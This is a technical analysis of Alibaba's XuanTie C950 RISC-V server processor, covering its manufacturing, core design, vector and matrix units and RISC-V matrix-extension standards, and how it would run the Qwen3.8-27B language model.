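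SMIC could therefore be the source of the "5nm process" in Alibaba's March statement, particularly since "5nm" is such an imprecise term. The C950's top speed of 3.2 GHz is weak evidence against this, because the Yitian 710 had the same top speed, whereas Huawei's SMIC-made phone processors run below 3 GHz. But phone chips have to save power, so the comparison is loose.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls the estimate conservative. These figures combine N+3 with the 7nm processes, and N+3 capacity alone is probably much smaller.

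Making C950 server chips would use little of that total. At about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, typical of a 7nm process, a chip with 30 billion transistors would take up roughly 330 square millimetres, and about 175 would fit on a wafer. If half of them worked, 1,000 wafers would yield nearly 90,000 processors. That many wafers is less than 2 per cent of SMIC's estimated monthly capacity in 2026.

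Securing wafers is the harder problem, because Huawei's AI chips compete for the same supply and Chinese companies that have just lost access to TSMC will want it too. Size is also a problem, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei cut the two main dies in its 2026 AI chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI thinks this was probably to get more working chips as Huawei came to depend on SMIC. At 330 square millimetres, a 64-core C950 chip would be somewhat smaller than those dies, but larger caches or more matrix units could easily make it as large.

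## The processor core and its vector and matrix units

The C950's speed with a language model depends mostly on its vector and matrix units. Alibaba has published less about these units than about the general-purpose part of each core, which contributes least to that speed. Even the number of matrix units in a 64-core chip is uncertain.

### How an instruction passes through the core

The instruction `mul x5, x6, x7` multiplies the numbers in two of the core's registers (storage slots), x6 and x7, and puts the product in x5. In a payroll program, x6 might hold the hours worked and x7 the hourly rate.

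The core fetches each instruction and decodes it, working out which operation to perform on which registers. The C950 decodes up to eight instructions per clock cycle, so at 3.2 GHz it could in theory start 25.6 billion per second. Ordinary programs reach a much lower rate because many instructions have to wait for results that aren't ready yet.

Fetching and decoding are the first steps in a 16-stage pipeline. Each stage takes one cycle, about 0.3 nanoseconds, so the multiplication takes at least 5 nanoseconds. Other instructions follow directly behind it. With more stages, each one has less work to do, which allows a faster clock, but a wrong guess wastes more cycles. If the payroll program next checks whether the hours exceed 40, the core has to guess the answer to know which instructions to fetch. If it detects a wrong guess 12 stages later, it has wasted 12 cycles, enough to decode 96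 instructions.

The hours may also not have arrived from main memory yet. An out-of-order core postpones the multiplication and continues with later instructions that don't need its result, such as looking up the next employee's name. Its window is the number of unfinished instructions it can track, which Alibaba puts at more than 1,000 for the C950. Fetching data from main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, or 320 cycles. At three instructions per cycle, the core would get through 960 instructions in that time, so a window of this size could cover almost the whole wait. AMD's Zen 5 core can track 448, but companies don't all count the same way, and Alibaba's figure may be generous.

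Caches make these waits less frequent by keeping recently used data close to the core. The first-level cache returns a number in four cycles, according to a passage from The Register in Briefly's *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized for Chinese AI*. Each core also has its own second-level cache, so other cores can't evict its data. The optional third-level cache serves the whole cluster, and the clusters exchange data over AMBA CHI, a connection standard from Arm, as 钟 reported.

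Even with the largest options, eight clusters would have 256 megabytes of second- and third-level cache, less than 2 per cent of the size of a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B. The model reads each parameter once per token, so caches help it much less than they help a payroll program, which uses the same tax table for every employee.

Tests on older XuanTie cores suggest that other parts of a core matter as much as its arithmetic units. *Performance Evaluation of Fast Fourier Transforms on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (2026) compares several processors on a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. The C920v2 core in Sophgo's SG2044 averaged about 15 per cent of the speed of a Zen 5 core in a laptop chip. The Zen 5 core can do twice as much arithmetic per cycle, but accounting for that still leaves it more than three times as fast. The paper's other explanations are cache bandwidth, instruction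 reordering and branch prediction. The laptop chip also has a faster clock. XuanTie has improved reordering in the C950.

### What the SPECint2006 score measures

Alibaba's main performance claim for the core is a score above 70 on SPECint2006. This benchmark times 12 programs, including a compiler, a chess engine and a video encoder. A score of 70 means a processor is, on average, 70 times as fast as a Sun workstation from 1997. CNX Software lists the result as "22+/GHz", which gives just over 70 at 3.2 GHz. NetEase (网易) lists the scores of the C925, C930 and C950 as 12, 17 and 22, which must also be per gigahertz.

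Alibaba's comparison with an earlier core makes the C950's improvement look larger by skipping a generation. On launch day, Deep News' *Alibaba Unveils Next-Gen Xuantie C950 Processor with Over 3x Performance Leap* (2026) reported an overall improvement of more than three times over the "previous-generation" C920, with more than four times the memory bandwidth. The C950 does about 30 per cent more per clock cycle than the C930, which came between the two, and that is a good but not dramatic gain for one generation.

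Part of the threefold gain may also come from clock speed. If Alibaba compared the C950 with a C920 running at 2.6 GHz, the SG2044's top speed, the faster clock accounts for a factor of about 1.2 and the new design for about 2.5. The bandwidth claim presumably refers to how fast the core or cluster can take in data, since the C950's customers decide how much main memory bandwidth their chips have.

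SPEC, the consortium behind SPECint2006, replaced the benchmark with a new suite in 2017 and retired it in January 2018. By then, compiler writers had found tricks that greatly sped up some of its programs but did little for other software. SPEC no longer reviews or publishes SPECint2006 results, so the score of 70 is Alibaba's own figure. Chip designers still quote the benchmark because it lets them compare a new core with their older ones.

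The comparison with Apple's M1 uses the newer suite, SPECint2017. Sharwood reported in The Register that photos from the launch suggested a result of "2.6GHz". He added that, according to an analysis by the Google researcher Laurie Kirk, this put the C950 nearly level with the M1, which Apple launched in 2020. Benchmark results aren't measured in gigahertz, so the figure is probably 2.6 per gigahertz, or about 8.3 at full speed. The M1 is a fair comparison for the design because it is also a 5nm chip with a top speed of 3.2 GHz. But it has only four fast cores, and a server chip with 64 might overheat if it ran them all at 3.2 GHz.

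None of these scores involves the matrix unit, so they are nearly useless for predicting how fast a C950 server would run Qwen3.8-27B. They do help in judging how well it would run a database or a web server.

### One multiplication, three kinds of instruction

Suppose a model has to multiply a matrix (a table of parameters) by a vector (a list of numbers). The matrix has four rows and four columns, its first row is 2, 0, 1, 3, and the vector is 1, 4, 2, 1. The first number of the answer is 2×1 + 0×4 + 1×2 + 3×1 = 7. Each of the other three rows also takes four multiplications, so the total is 16 on any hardware.

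**Scalar instructions** handle one multiplication at a time. A single instruction can multiply two numbers and add the product to the running total, so the arithmetic takes 16 instructions. The core needs another 20 to load the matrix and the vector from memory, and four to store the answer.

**Vector instructions** handle a row or column at a time. A 128-bit vector register holds four 32-bit numbers, which is one column of the matrix. The first instruction multiplies the first column by 1, the next multiplies the second column by 4 and adds the result to the total, and so on. The arithmetic takes four instructions. Setting the vector length, loading the numbers and storing the answer take another ten.

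A single matrix instruction multiplies the whole matrix by the vector. Before that, the program needs three instructions to set the dimensions, one to clear space for the result and two to load the numbers. Afterwards, it needs one more to store the result.

| Kind of instruction | Arithmetic instructions, one vector | All instructions, one vector | Arithmetic instructions, four vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
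| Scalar | 16 | 40 | 64 |
| Vector (128-bit) | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Matrix | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The last column shows that multiplying four vectors instead of one takes four times as many scalar or vector instructions, but still only one matrix instruction. With a single vector, that matrix instruction uses only a quarter of its capacity. A model writing an answer for one user normally has just one vector to multiply at each step.

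Using fewer instructions also doesn't make the calculation proportionally faster. The matrix instruction may take many cycles, and all three methods have to fetch the same 16 parameters from memory.

The C950's vector unit uses version 1.0 of RISC-V's standard vector instructions (RVV). RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, ratified that version in 2021. *Great Expectations* (Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) explains that a programmer can write RVV code without knowing how long the vectors are. The same program handles four numbers per instruction on one processor and sixteen on another. Intel's AVX-512 instructions, by contrast, have a fixed width, so software has to target that width explicitly.

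CNX Software's list of specifications for the C950 doesn't include a vector length. The C950 supports the RVA23 profile, a standard bundle of RISC-V features that requires vectors of at least 128 bits. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026) reports that the SG2044 has 128-bit vectors, while the Intel server processor in the same comparison has two 512-bit units per core. If the C950 also uses 128-bit vectors, each of its vector instructions processes a quarter as much data as a 512-bit Intel instruction.

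### The matrix instructions and the TPE

XuanTie calls its matrix instructions the Attached Matrix Extension (AME). *AME-PIM* (Venieri, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the proposal with four "tile" registers for inputs and four accumulation registers for results. A program first sets three dimensions, M, K and N. In the example above, they are 4, 4 and 1 because the matrix has four rows and four columns, and there is one vector. Other instructions load and store tiles, move numbers between registers, or work on each number separately, for instance by adding two tiles.

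The C950 probably lacks separate accumulation registers. CNX Software lists its AME version as 0.5, and XuanTie's *RISC-V Matrix Extension Specification Proposal V0.6.0* presents those registers as new in version 0.6. The company's earlier instructions kept inputs and results in one set of matrix registers, according to RISC-V International's *XuanTie Matrix Multiply Extension Instructions*.

Inputs and results can share registers because they are the same size. Before version 0.6, the number of rows in a matrix register was its row length in bits divided by 32. A register with 128-bit rows therefore had four rows and held 64 numbers of 8 bits each. Multiplying the contents of two such registers took 256 multiplications and produced a four-by-four table of 32-bit totals. That table took up 64 bytes, the same as each input. The tradeoff was a fixed shape, which version 0.6 lets programmers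 adjust.

The Tensor Processing Engine (TPE) carries out these instructions. 李 reported that the matrix engine and a vector engine share one address space with the CPU. The TPE can therefore read a model's parameters from wherever the core has put them in memory. A separate graphics card usually has its own memory, so a program has to copy the parameters there first. 李 presents the vector engine as a new product alongside the matrix engine, but it may just be another name for the core's RVV unit, the only vector hardware that CNX Software lists.

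#### How fast a TPE is

Each TPE reportedly performs 8 trillion operations per second (8 TOPS). This figure is less certain than the clock speed or the cache sizes because CNX Software's summary of the datasheet doesn't include it. The summary also doesn't give the number of TPEs or the precision at which the 8 TOPS holds.

Peddie writes that Alibaba integrated the matrix and vector engines "directly into the CPU core", which suggests one TPE per core. CNX Software calls the TPE a coprocessor, which could equally mean a unit shared by eight cores. Apple's M1 has a shared matrix unit in each cluster, so this arrangement would not be unusual.

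The 8 TOPS figure probably refers to 8-bit integers, because chip companies normally quote TOPS at that precision, but the arithmetic doesn't confirm it. At 3.2 GHz, 8 TOPS means 2,500 operations per cycle, or 1,250 multiplications each followed by an addition. Designers usually build such units with a power-of-two number of multipliers, and 1,250 isn't a power of two. A unit with 2,048 multipliers running at 2 GHz would reach 8.2 TOPS, so the TPE may have a slower clock than the core.

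Matrix units typically double their speed when the numbers have half as many bits. On that assumption, a 64-core chip would have these peak speeds with 8-bit numbers:

| Precision at which one TPE reaches 8 TOPS | One TPE per core | One TPE per cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 1,024 TOPS | 128 TOPS |
| 8-bit | 512 TOPS | 64 TOPS |
| 4-bit | 256 TOPS | 32 TOPS |

The fastest possibility is 32 times the slowest. Which one is correct also affects whether TSMC could have made the chip without a licence under the older US rules. The chip would score 4,096 on the performance measure in those rules with one 8-bit TPE per core, which is between the thresholds of 1,600 and 4,800, but only 512 with one per cluster, which is well below both.

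### Number formats and shared scale factors

The formats attributed to the TPE range from FP16 down to INT4. FP16 is a 16-bit format with a movable decimal point, so it can hold both 0.0004 and 4,000, to about three significant digits. INT8 holds whole numbers from −128 to 127, and INT4 only those from −8 to 7. Model parameters are mostly small fractions, so software that stores them in INT8 or INT4 also has to store a scale factor, which it multiplies the whole numbers by to convert them back to fractions.

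Using one scale factor for a large table works badly at 4 bits. If the largest parameter in the table is 3.0, the available values are about 0.5 apart, so a parameter of 0.047 is rounded to zero. Micro-scaling formats avoid this by giving every block of 32 numbers its own scale factor, which is always a power of two. AMD, Intel, Nvidia and other companies published these formats as an open standard in 2023.

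In the 4-bit version, each number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. The table below shows four parameters from a block whose scale factor is 1/128.

| Original | Divided by the scale factor | Stored in 4 bits | Value the model uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.012 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 0.0117 |
| −0.031 | −3.97 | −4 | −0.0313 |
| 0.047 | 6.02 | 6 | 0.0469 |
| 0.006 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.0078 |

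The last parameter is off by 30 per cent, but the larger ones, which affect the result more, are very close. The shared factor takes up 8 bits, so each number takes 4.25 bits on average. At that size, 27 billion parameters would occupy a little over 14 gigabytes.

Hardware that supports the format can multiply 32 pairs of low-precision numbers, add the products and apply the scale factors once at the end. Other hardware has to convert the numbers to a larger format first. *Native Block-Quantized Matrix Multiplication and Explicit K/V Residency with Dual-View Access* (2026) tests this kind of arithmetic on a simulated RISC-V vector processor. It reports the matrix multiplication separately from the complete calculation, which also includes converting the model's intermediate results to the smaller format while it runs. A TOPS figure leaves out that conversion because it counts only multiplications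 and additions.

It is not clear how the TPE would apply the scale factors. Venieri and colleagues' description of XuanTie's proposal covers floating-point, whole-number and mixed-precision multiplication, but not shared scale factors. XuanTie may have added instructions for them, or its software may apply them on the vector unit. The *AI Compute Extensions (ACE) Specification* (2026), from Intel and AMD's x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group, takes the first approach and gives the scale factors their own registers.

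### XuanTie's AME and the RISC-V standards

The AME extension in the C950 is XuanTie's own proposal. RISC-V International is developing a separate, official extension with the same name, but its details aren't settled.

The official work began in 2023 with a review of what RISC-V lacked. RISC-V International's vector specialists proposed two groups to suit different markets, with AME aimed mainly at AI (RISC-V International, 2025). A third group followed in 2026. The three designs differ mostly in where they store the numbers.

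| Extension | Where it keeps the numbers | State in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated (IME) | The existing vector registers | Complete first draft, not ratified |
| Vector-matrix (VME) | Vector registers for the inputs, new ones for the results | Group approved in February |
| Attached (AME) | Separate registers for inputs and results | Group extended by a year in July |
| XuanTie's AME 0.5 | XuanTie's own matrix registers | Listed for the C950 |

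IME needs the least new hardware, which suits small devices. AME allows the most multiplications per cycle but takes up the most space. According to SemiWiki's account of a SiFive talk, simpler instructions that extend the vector unit suit generating an answer for a single user. These instructions are also closer to completion. RISC-V International's architecture reviewers approved two families of them in November 2025.

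Work on the official AME has moved slowly. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* reports that the AME group approved a package of instructions by 17 votes to 1 in September 2025, then in December recalled a vote on which number formats to support so that it could design something more flexible. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* records the one-year extension, which passed by 22 votes to none. It lists no vote to freeze or ratify any matrix extension up to late August 2026.

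IME is further along but also unfinished. *Integrated matrix extension* (Moreira, 2026) is a request to merge the draft into the official manual, and it was still open in June. LLVM (2026), a widely used compiler project, labels its support for the instructions experimental because the extension is unfinished.

The committee in charge knows that having several designs is a problem. In RISC-V International's *2026-02-04 TSC Meeting* (2026), one member warned that IME and VME were similar but incompatible, and so could split the software ecosystem. Others replied that VME's extra registers allow speeds that IME can't reach. The committee rejected a proposal to require the VME group to study whether the two could converge. Another participant pointed out that matrix extensions were already behind schedule.

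IME may not suit everyone either. RISC-V International's *2026-04-01 TSC Meeting* (2026) records that Nick Brown, the Edinburgh researcher who tried the C950, doubted IME's relevance to scientific computing because it lacked support for 64-bit floating-point numbers.

Chip companies have not waited for RISC-V's official matrix standards. SpacemiT, another Chinese designer, has instructions based on parts of its own Intrinsic Matrix Extension, according to binutils Newspaper's *RISC-V* (2026). SpacemiT also abbreviates that name to IME, but its specification is not RISC-V International's Integrated Matrix Extension. SiFive submitted a proposal to the AME group and also offers it under its own name. LLVM's *Add MC layer support for XSfmm* warns that SiFive's instructions use encodings that RISC-V reserves for official instructions, so a later standard could assign the same encodings to different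 instructions. Design & Reuse's *Nuclei Releases the NI1000 Series General-Purpose Compute Core* announces a core with VME support, although the VME group only received its approval in February.

#### What this costs software authors

A program that uses XuanTie's matrix instructions will normally stop with an error on a SiFive or SpacemiT processor. A programmer who wants fast matrix multiplication on all three has to write three versions of the code and have the program check which processor it is running on. RVV code needs only one version, although it may need tuning for each processor.

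Each version also takes specialised work. XuanTie supplies its own compiler, assembler, emulator and neural-network library for its proposal. LLVM's *Support XSfmm C intrinsics* explains that programmers using SiFive's instructions must track which tile is in use and when it becomes free. Compilers do this automatically for ordinary numbers, but LLVM's developers left it to the programmer for tiles, partly because moving a tile out to memory and back is slow and a compiler might do it without the programmer noticing.

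The few people who write mathematical libraries do most of this work. Someone who runs Qwen through such a library may never see a matrix instruction. Alibaba can do the work more easily than most because it develops the processor, the library and the model. An outside developer with a new kind of model has less reason to optimise it for a processor that few people own.

RISC-V International's vector specialists are trying to agree on common software functions, so that programmers can call the same function on every processor and let the library handle the differences. Programs would then not need rewriting for each processor, though they might still need recompiling. DAMO Academy's Meng Jianyi acknowledged the wider problem in October, saying that RISC-V's many optional features had led to "phased fragmentation", but he expected the architecture to become more unified.

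Intel and AMD processors had a similar gap until recently. Intel introduced its AMX matrix instructions with the Sapphire Rapids server chips in 2023, and the joint ACE specification followed in June 2026, giving both companies one agreed document to build from. *Is x86 ready to ACE it?* (Lam and Nockert, 2026) noted in July that Intel's original unit was still the only one available in hardware. If RISC-V International ratifies its own AME in 2027, C950 servers arriving that year will still have XuanTie's version, and library authors will have to support both for as long as those servers stay in use.

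## The Qwen3.8-27B model and how the processor divides its work

Qwen3.8-27B accepts text, images and video, and produces text. Producing one token takes roughly 26 billion multiplications, and in a short conversation about 99 per cent of them involve the model's parameters. The C950's matrix unit does most of these. The vector unit and the general-purpose cores do the rest of the work, which is a small part of the arithmetic but can still delay the whole computation.

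ITBear reports which of the processor's units handle the main steps but omits some steps that matter with long prompts. XuanTie has published some of the software involved, but apparently not the parts written for the C950's matrix unit.

### What the model can do

Qwen3.8-27B has open weights, so anyone can download its parameters. *Day 14｜Qwen3.8-27B 與 Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 加碼實測* (ivanusto, 2026), a blog post that tests the model on a small Nvidia desktop computer, the DGX Spark, gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0. This licence lets people modify the model and sell products that use it. It will also let outsiders test C950 servers with the same model as Alibaba.

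The Qwen team's model card, the document that accompanies the weights, compares the model with its predecessor and with Claude Opus 4.6 Max, from the American company Anthropic. Three of the results, in per cent, are:

| Benchmark | Task | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changing the code of real software projects | 61.7 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
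| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer through its screen | 84.3 | 63.9 | 72.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answering expert questions in many subjects | 30.8 | 24.0 | 40.0 |

ITBear used the first row to say that the model beats Anthropic's flagship, and added that developers call Qwen3.8-27B the "home edition of Opus". The comparison is uneven because the Qwen team used the officially reported SWE-bench Pro score for Opus, but retested the other models after correcting faulty tasks in the benchmark. The same model card also cites documentation for Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.6 wasn't Anthropic's newest model.

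The comparison with Qwen3.6-27B is more informative because both models were run on the same tests, but some of the percentages in the press need context. The "217 per cent" improvement that ITBear reports on DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, is a rise from 13.3 to 42.2, so the new model still fails more than half of the tasks.

By default, the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. 李娜 (2026), in *Qwen3.8-27B 登顶全球开源榜第一，曾经的「源神」又回来了！*, reports that the model topped a ranking of open models, but calls overthinking its biggest problem. At 30 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take five and a half minutes. Unless the XuanTie team switched reasoning off, the announced 1.9 seconds would be the wait for the first token of the reasoning, not of the answer.

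Users can switch it off or choose a lower level of effort. According to the model card, lower effort doesn't always save time on long tasks, because the model may make more mistakes and have to try again.

### The two kinds of layer

The model represents the current token as a list of 5,120 numbers. Each of the 64 layers adjusts this list in turn, using information from earlier tokens. The layers form 16 blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one gated attention layer. A feed-forward network follows every layer and processes the current token without using information from other tokens.

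An attention layer turns each token into three kinds of list: a query, a key and a value. The key works like the label on a folder, the value like its contents, and the query like a search term. The layer compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far, then takes a weighted average of the values *v*:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of a key, 256 numbers. Suppose there are three tokens with values 10, 20 and 30, and the comparisons give 2, 0 and 0 after dividing by √d. The first token gets 79 per cent of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, so the output is 13.2. "Gated" means that the layer then multiplies each number in the output by a factor between 0 and 1, which can suppress parts of it.

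An attention layer updates its memory by adding the new key and value to a list called the attention cache, which grows with every token.

A Gated DeltaNet layer instead keeps tables of fixed size, which together are its state. For each new token *t*, it updates a table *S* and then reads from it:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

The layer first multiplies the old table by α, a number between 0 and 1, so that older information fades. It then looks up the new key in the faded table, compares the result with the new value, and writes back a fraction β of the difference. Suppose the table returns 4 for some key and the new value is 10. With α at 0.9 and β at 0.5, the 4 fades to 3.6, which differs from 10 by 6.4. The layer adds half of that difference, so the table now returns 6.8.

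Writing the difference lets new information replace old. If a story first describes a door as open and later as closed, a Gated DeltaNet layer can overwrite "open" with "closed", while a layer that only added values would end up with a mixture of both.

But a table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long document, which is the usual reason for keeping some attention layers. ivanusto tested the combination by hiding a piece of information at the beginning, middle or end of a document of about 121,000 tokens. The model found it each time, though ivanusto points out that this is about the easiest long-document test there is.

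### How much memory the model needs

According to the model card, each attention layer has four sets of keys and values, with 256 numbers in each key and each value. The attention cache therefore holds 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, or 4,096 bytes at 16 bits per number. The 16 attention layers together need 65,536 bytes per token. If all 64 layers used the same kind of attention, they would need four times as much.

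| Length of the conversation | Attention cache in Qwen3.8-27B | With attention in all 64 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.52 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 256,000 tokens | 16.8 GB | 67 GB |

The 48 Gated DeltaNet layers each have 48 tables of 128 by 128 numbers, about 38 million numbers in all. At 32 bits each, they occupy 0.15 GB, however long the conversation is.

ivanusto checked this arithmetic on the DGX Spark with a cache that used 8 bits per number. The formula gives 32 kilobytes per token, and the serving software reported 34.5 at its longer context setting. ivanusto attributes the difference to the fixed state and to padding. Decode speed also held up well, falling by only 15 per cent as the prompt grew from about 8,000 to 121,000 tokens. Prefill slowed by 36 per cent.

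The parameters themselves usually take up more memory than the cache. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 - How to Run Locally*, a guide from a company that produces quantised models, recommends these amounts:

| Precision | Total memory needed |
| --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 56 GB |
| 8-bit | 31 GB |
| 4-bit | 16 to 19 GB |

The 4-bit figure is higher than the roughly 14 GB that the parameters and their scale factors should need, partly because makers of 4-bit copies usually keep the most sensitive tables at higher precision. A 4-bit copy with a 256,000-token conversation would need at least 33 GB, about half of it for a 16-bit cache.

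Any ordinary server has enough memory for this, so the main reason to quantise the model on a C950 server would be speed.

Some quantised formats lose much more accuracy than others. ivanusto compared how well quantised copies and the 16-bit original predicted a sample of English text. An 8-bit copy was 0.06 per cent worse than the original. A popular 4-bit format was 0.5 per cent worse, while a copy in Nvidia's own 4-bit format was 4.6 per cent worse, even though its file was larger. For both 4-bit formats, the losses were nearly twice as large on Traditional Chinese text. If the XuanTie team used a 4-bit copy to reach 30 tokens per second, readers would also need to know the format to judge how much accuracy was lost.

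### Multi-token prediction

Qwen3.8-27B includes a small component that predicts several tokens ahead, a feature called multi-token prediction (MTP). The main model checks these predictions together in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. After "The capital of France", for example, the predictions might be "is", "Paris" and "and". If the main model accepts the first two and replaces the third with a full stop, one pass produces three tokens instead of one.

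The feature is optional. Most examples in the vLLM documentation for Huawei's AI chips enable it with three guesses at a time, and Unsloth recommends an extra 1 to 2 GB of memory for it.

ivanusto measured the benefit of a closely related method. The AI company Perplexity distributes a version of Qwen3.8-27B with a separate small model that guesses seven tokens at a time. It wrote 25.0 tokens per second with the guesses and 10.7 without them, on the same computer. The gain depends on the text, since a standard piece of program code is easier to guess than an unusual sentence.

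Multi-token prediction would suit the C950's matrix unit, because the current token and three guesses give the unit four vectors to multiply at once, which wastes less of its capacity. Wrong guesses create some extra work in the Gated DeltaNet layers, though. When the main model rejects a guess, the software can delete the last entries from an attention layer's cache, but a Gated DeltaNet layer has already changed its tables, so the software has to keep an earlier copy of them or recompute it.

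ITBear did not say whether the XuanTie team used this feature. If the team did, and the gain was similar to ivanusto's, generating 30 tokens per second would take only about 13 passes through the model per second, which would put far less strain on the memory.

### One token's path through a layer

The dimensions on the model card also show where the parameters are, assuming each feed-forward network has the usual three tables. The total is 26.9 billion, close to the 27 billion in the model's name, which suggests the assumption is right.

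| Part of the model | Parameters | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward networks | 17.1 billion | 64% |
| Gated DeltaNet layers | 5.6 billion | 21% |
| Attention layers | 1.7 billion | 6% |
| Tables that convert tokens to numbers and back | 2.5 billion | 9% |

According to ITBear, the matrix unit handles the feed-forward networks and the attention layers' tables. It presumably handles the Gated DeltaNet tables too, since they need the same kind of multiplication. The table below shows how a token passes through an attention layer and the feed-forward network after it.

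| Step | Size of the job | Unit on the C950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Normalise the token's numbers | 5,120 numbers | Vector |
| 2. Compute queries, keys, values and gates | 73 million parameters | Matrix |
| 3. Encode the token's position | 64 numbers in each query and key | Vector |
| 4. Compare with earlier tokens and average their values | Grows with the conversation | ITBear did not specify |
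| 5. Convert the result back to 5,120 numbers | 31 million parameters | Matrix |
| 6. Normalise again | 5,120 numbers | Vector |
| 7. Apply the feed-forward network | 267 million parameters | Matrix |

Normalisation keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the model's 64 layers. The model uses RMSNorm, which divides each number in a list by the square root of the average of their squares. For a list containing 3 and 4, the average square is 12.5 and its root is 3.54, so the results are 0.85 and 1.13. The layer then multiplies each result by a factor learned in training. If the C950's vectors are 128 bits long, one instruction can handle eight 16-bit numbers, so a single operation on the model's full list of 5,120 numbers takes 640 instructions.

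Position encoding (RoPE) groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tokens 5 and 8 differ by the same angle as tokens 105 and 108, so the comparison in step 4 reflects how far apart two tokens are. Qwen3.8-27B rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers (32 pairs) in each query or key.

Step 4 is the most important gap in ITBear's description. In a 1,000-token conversation, it takes about 0.2 billion multiplications per token, which is negligible. At 256,000 tokens, it takes about 50 billion per token, twice as many as all the parameters need. Either the matrix unit or the vector unit could do this step. The 24 queries share four sets of keys and values, six queries to a set, so the matrix unit would have six vectors to multiply at once. The softmax function, which turns the results into weights, works on long lists of numbers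 and suits the vector unit.

In a Gated DeltaNet layer, a state update replaces steps 3 and 4. ITBear listed "state updates" among the model's demands on a processor but did not say which unit handles them. The vector unit seems the natural choice during decode, when the layer applies only one key and one query to each table at a time. During prefill, software can process a group of prompt tokens together, which turns much of the update into matrix multiplication.

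The general-purpose cores start each step, keep track of where the caches are in memory, and choose the next token from about 248,000 candidates. They may also split the large tables among themselves. For example, a feed-forward network expands the token to 17,408 numbers, so each of 64 cores could compute 272 of them. All 64 must finish before the next step starts, so one slow core delays the rest.

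Poor control can greatly slow a model even when the arithmetic is fast. The vLLM documentation gives an example from Huawei's Ascend 950PR, an AI accelerator controlled by a separate CPU. Tying the control software to fixed CPU cores raised the decode speed for a single user from 32 to 63 tokens per second. The C950's matrix units share memory with the cores that control them, so this gain doesn't carry over directly, but the XuanTie team had to solve a similar problem with 64 cores.

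### What the SHL library does

SHL, XuanTie's library of kernels, already includes code for many of these steps. A kernel is a short piece of code for one standard calculation, such as matrix multiplication or softmax (SiFive, 2026).

The SHL library is older than the C950. RISC-V International published an article about its use on the C908, a smaller XuanTie core, and XuanTie's introduction to the library uses the example of an image-recognition model on the even simpler C906. ITBear reported several kinds of optimisation for Qwen3.8-27B.

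SHL has different matrix kernels for different levels of precision, and the C950's software can also choose a kernel based on the shape of the data. A 1,000-token prompt gives the matrix unit 1,000 vectors to multiply by the same table. During decode there may be only one vector, so a kernel that uses the vector unit might do just as well.

Programs normally store a table of weights row by row. A matrix instruction uses a small block with a few numbers from each of several rows. In a table with 5,120 columns of 16-bit numbers, each row starts 10,240 bytes after the previous one. SHL can rearrange the table so that each block is contiguous in memory. The weights don't change while the model runs, so the software needs to do this only once, when it loads the model.

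**Reusing buffers.** With a 1,000-token prompt, each list of intermediate results inside a feed-forward network takes about 35 MB. Giving each of the 64 layers its own space would take 2.2 GB. If every layer writes to the same space, the total stays at 35 MB and more of the data may remain in the caches.

**Fusing operations.** A fused kernel performs several steps before writing the result to memory. XuanTie's *TORQ-Tile*, a separate kernel library, has one that multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each column and limits the results to a given range. Three separate kernels would write the whole intermediate result to memory and read it back twice. ITBear did not list fusion among the optimisations for Qwen3.8-27B, but the technique is so common that the XuanTie team probably used it.

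ITBear gave no figures for how much any of these techniques contributed.

### Whether the C950 kernels are public

Parts of SHL are open source. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded that SHL had an Apache 2.0 licence and was last changed in June 2024, almost two years before the C950's launch. XuanTie's 2024 introduction to SHL lists 8-bit and 16-bit data types but no 4-bit ones. It also says SHL provides "optimized binary libraries", which people can run but can't easily read or improve.

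XuanTie's matrix instructions also have public code, but its documentation concentrates on image recognition. Alibaba's directions for one example refer to a separate "matrix" version of SHL that focuses on convolution, the main calculation in many image-recognition models. XuanTie's *riscv-matrix-extension-spec* combines SHL with two demonstrations, the image-recognition model ResNet-50 and a plain matrix multiplication.

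TORQ-Tile is more recent, with updates as late as March 2026, and provides the kind of matrix multiplication that language models need. But as of March, its listed kernels used only the standard vector instructions, in 16-bit and 32-bit floating point. XuanTie says these kernels can run on any RISC-V processor with the required extensions, so they don't use the hardware that distinguishes the C950.

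So none of these libraries contains a documented set of C950 matrix kernels for Qwen3.8-27B. XuanTie may have released such kernels later or elsewhere. In March it had 68 public code repositories, including a copy of the AI framework PyTorch. It updated that copy the day after the C950's launch.

Independent developers are building some of the missing software. *Day03：SGLang RVV Attention 後端怎麼接進來* (jui_ting_chen, 2026) describes an effort to add attention kernels for RISC-V vector instructions to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In early August the code was still awaiting acceptance into SGLang's official version. It would help on any processor with the standard vector unit, including the C950, but would not use XuanTie's matrix unit.

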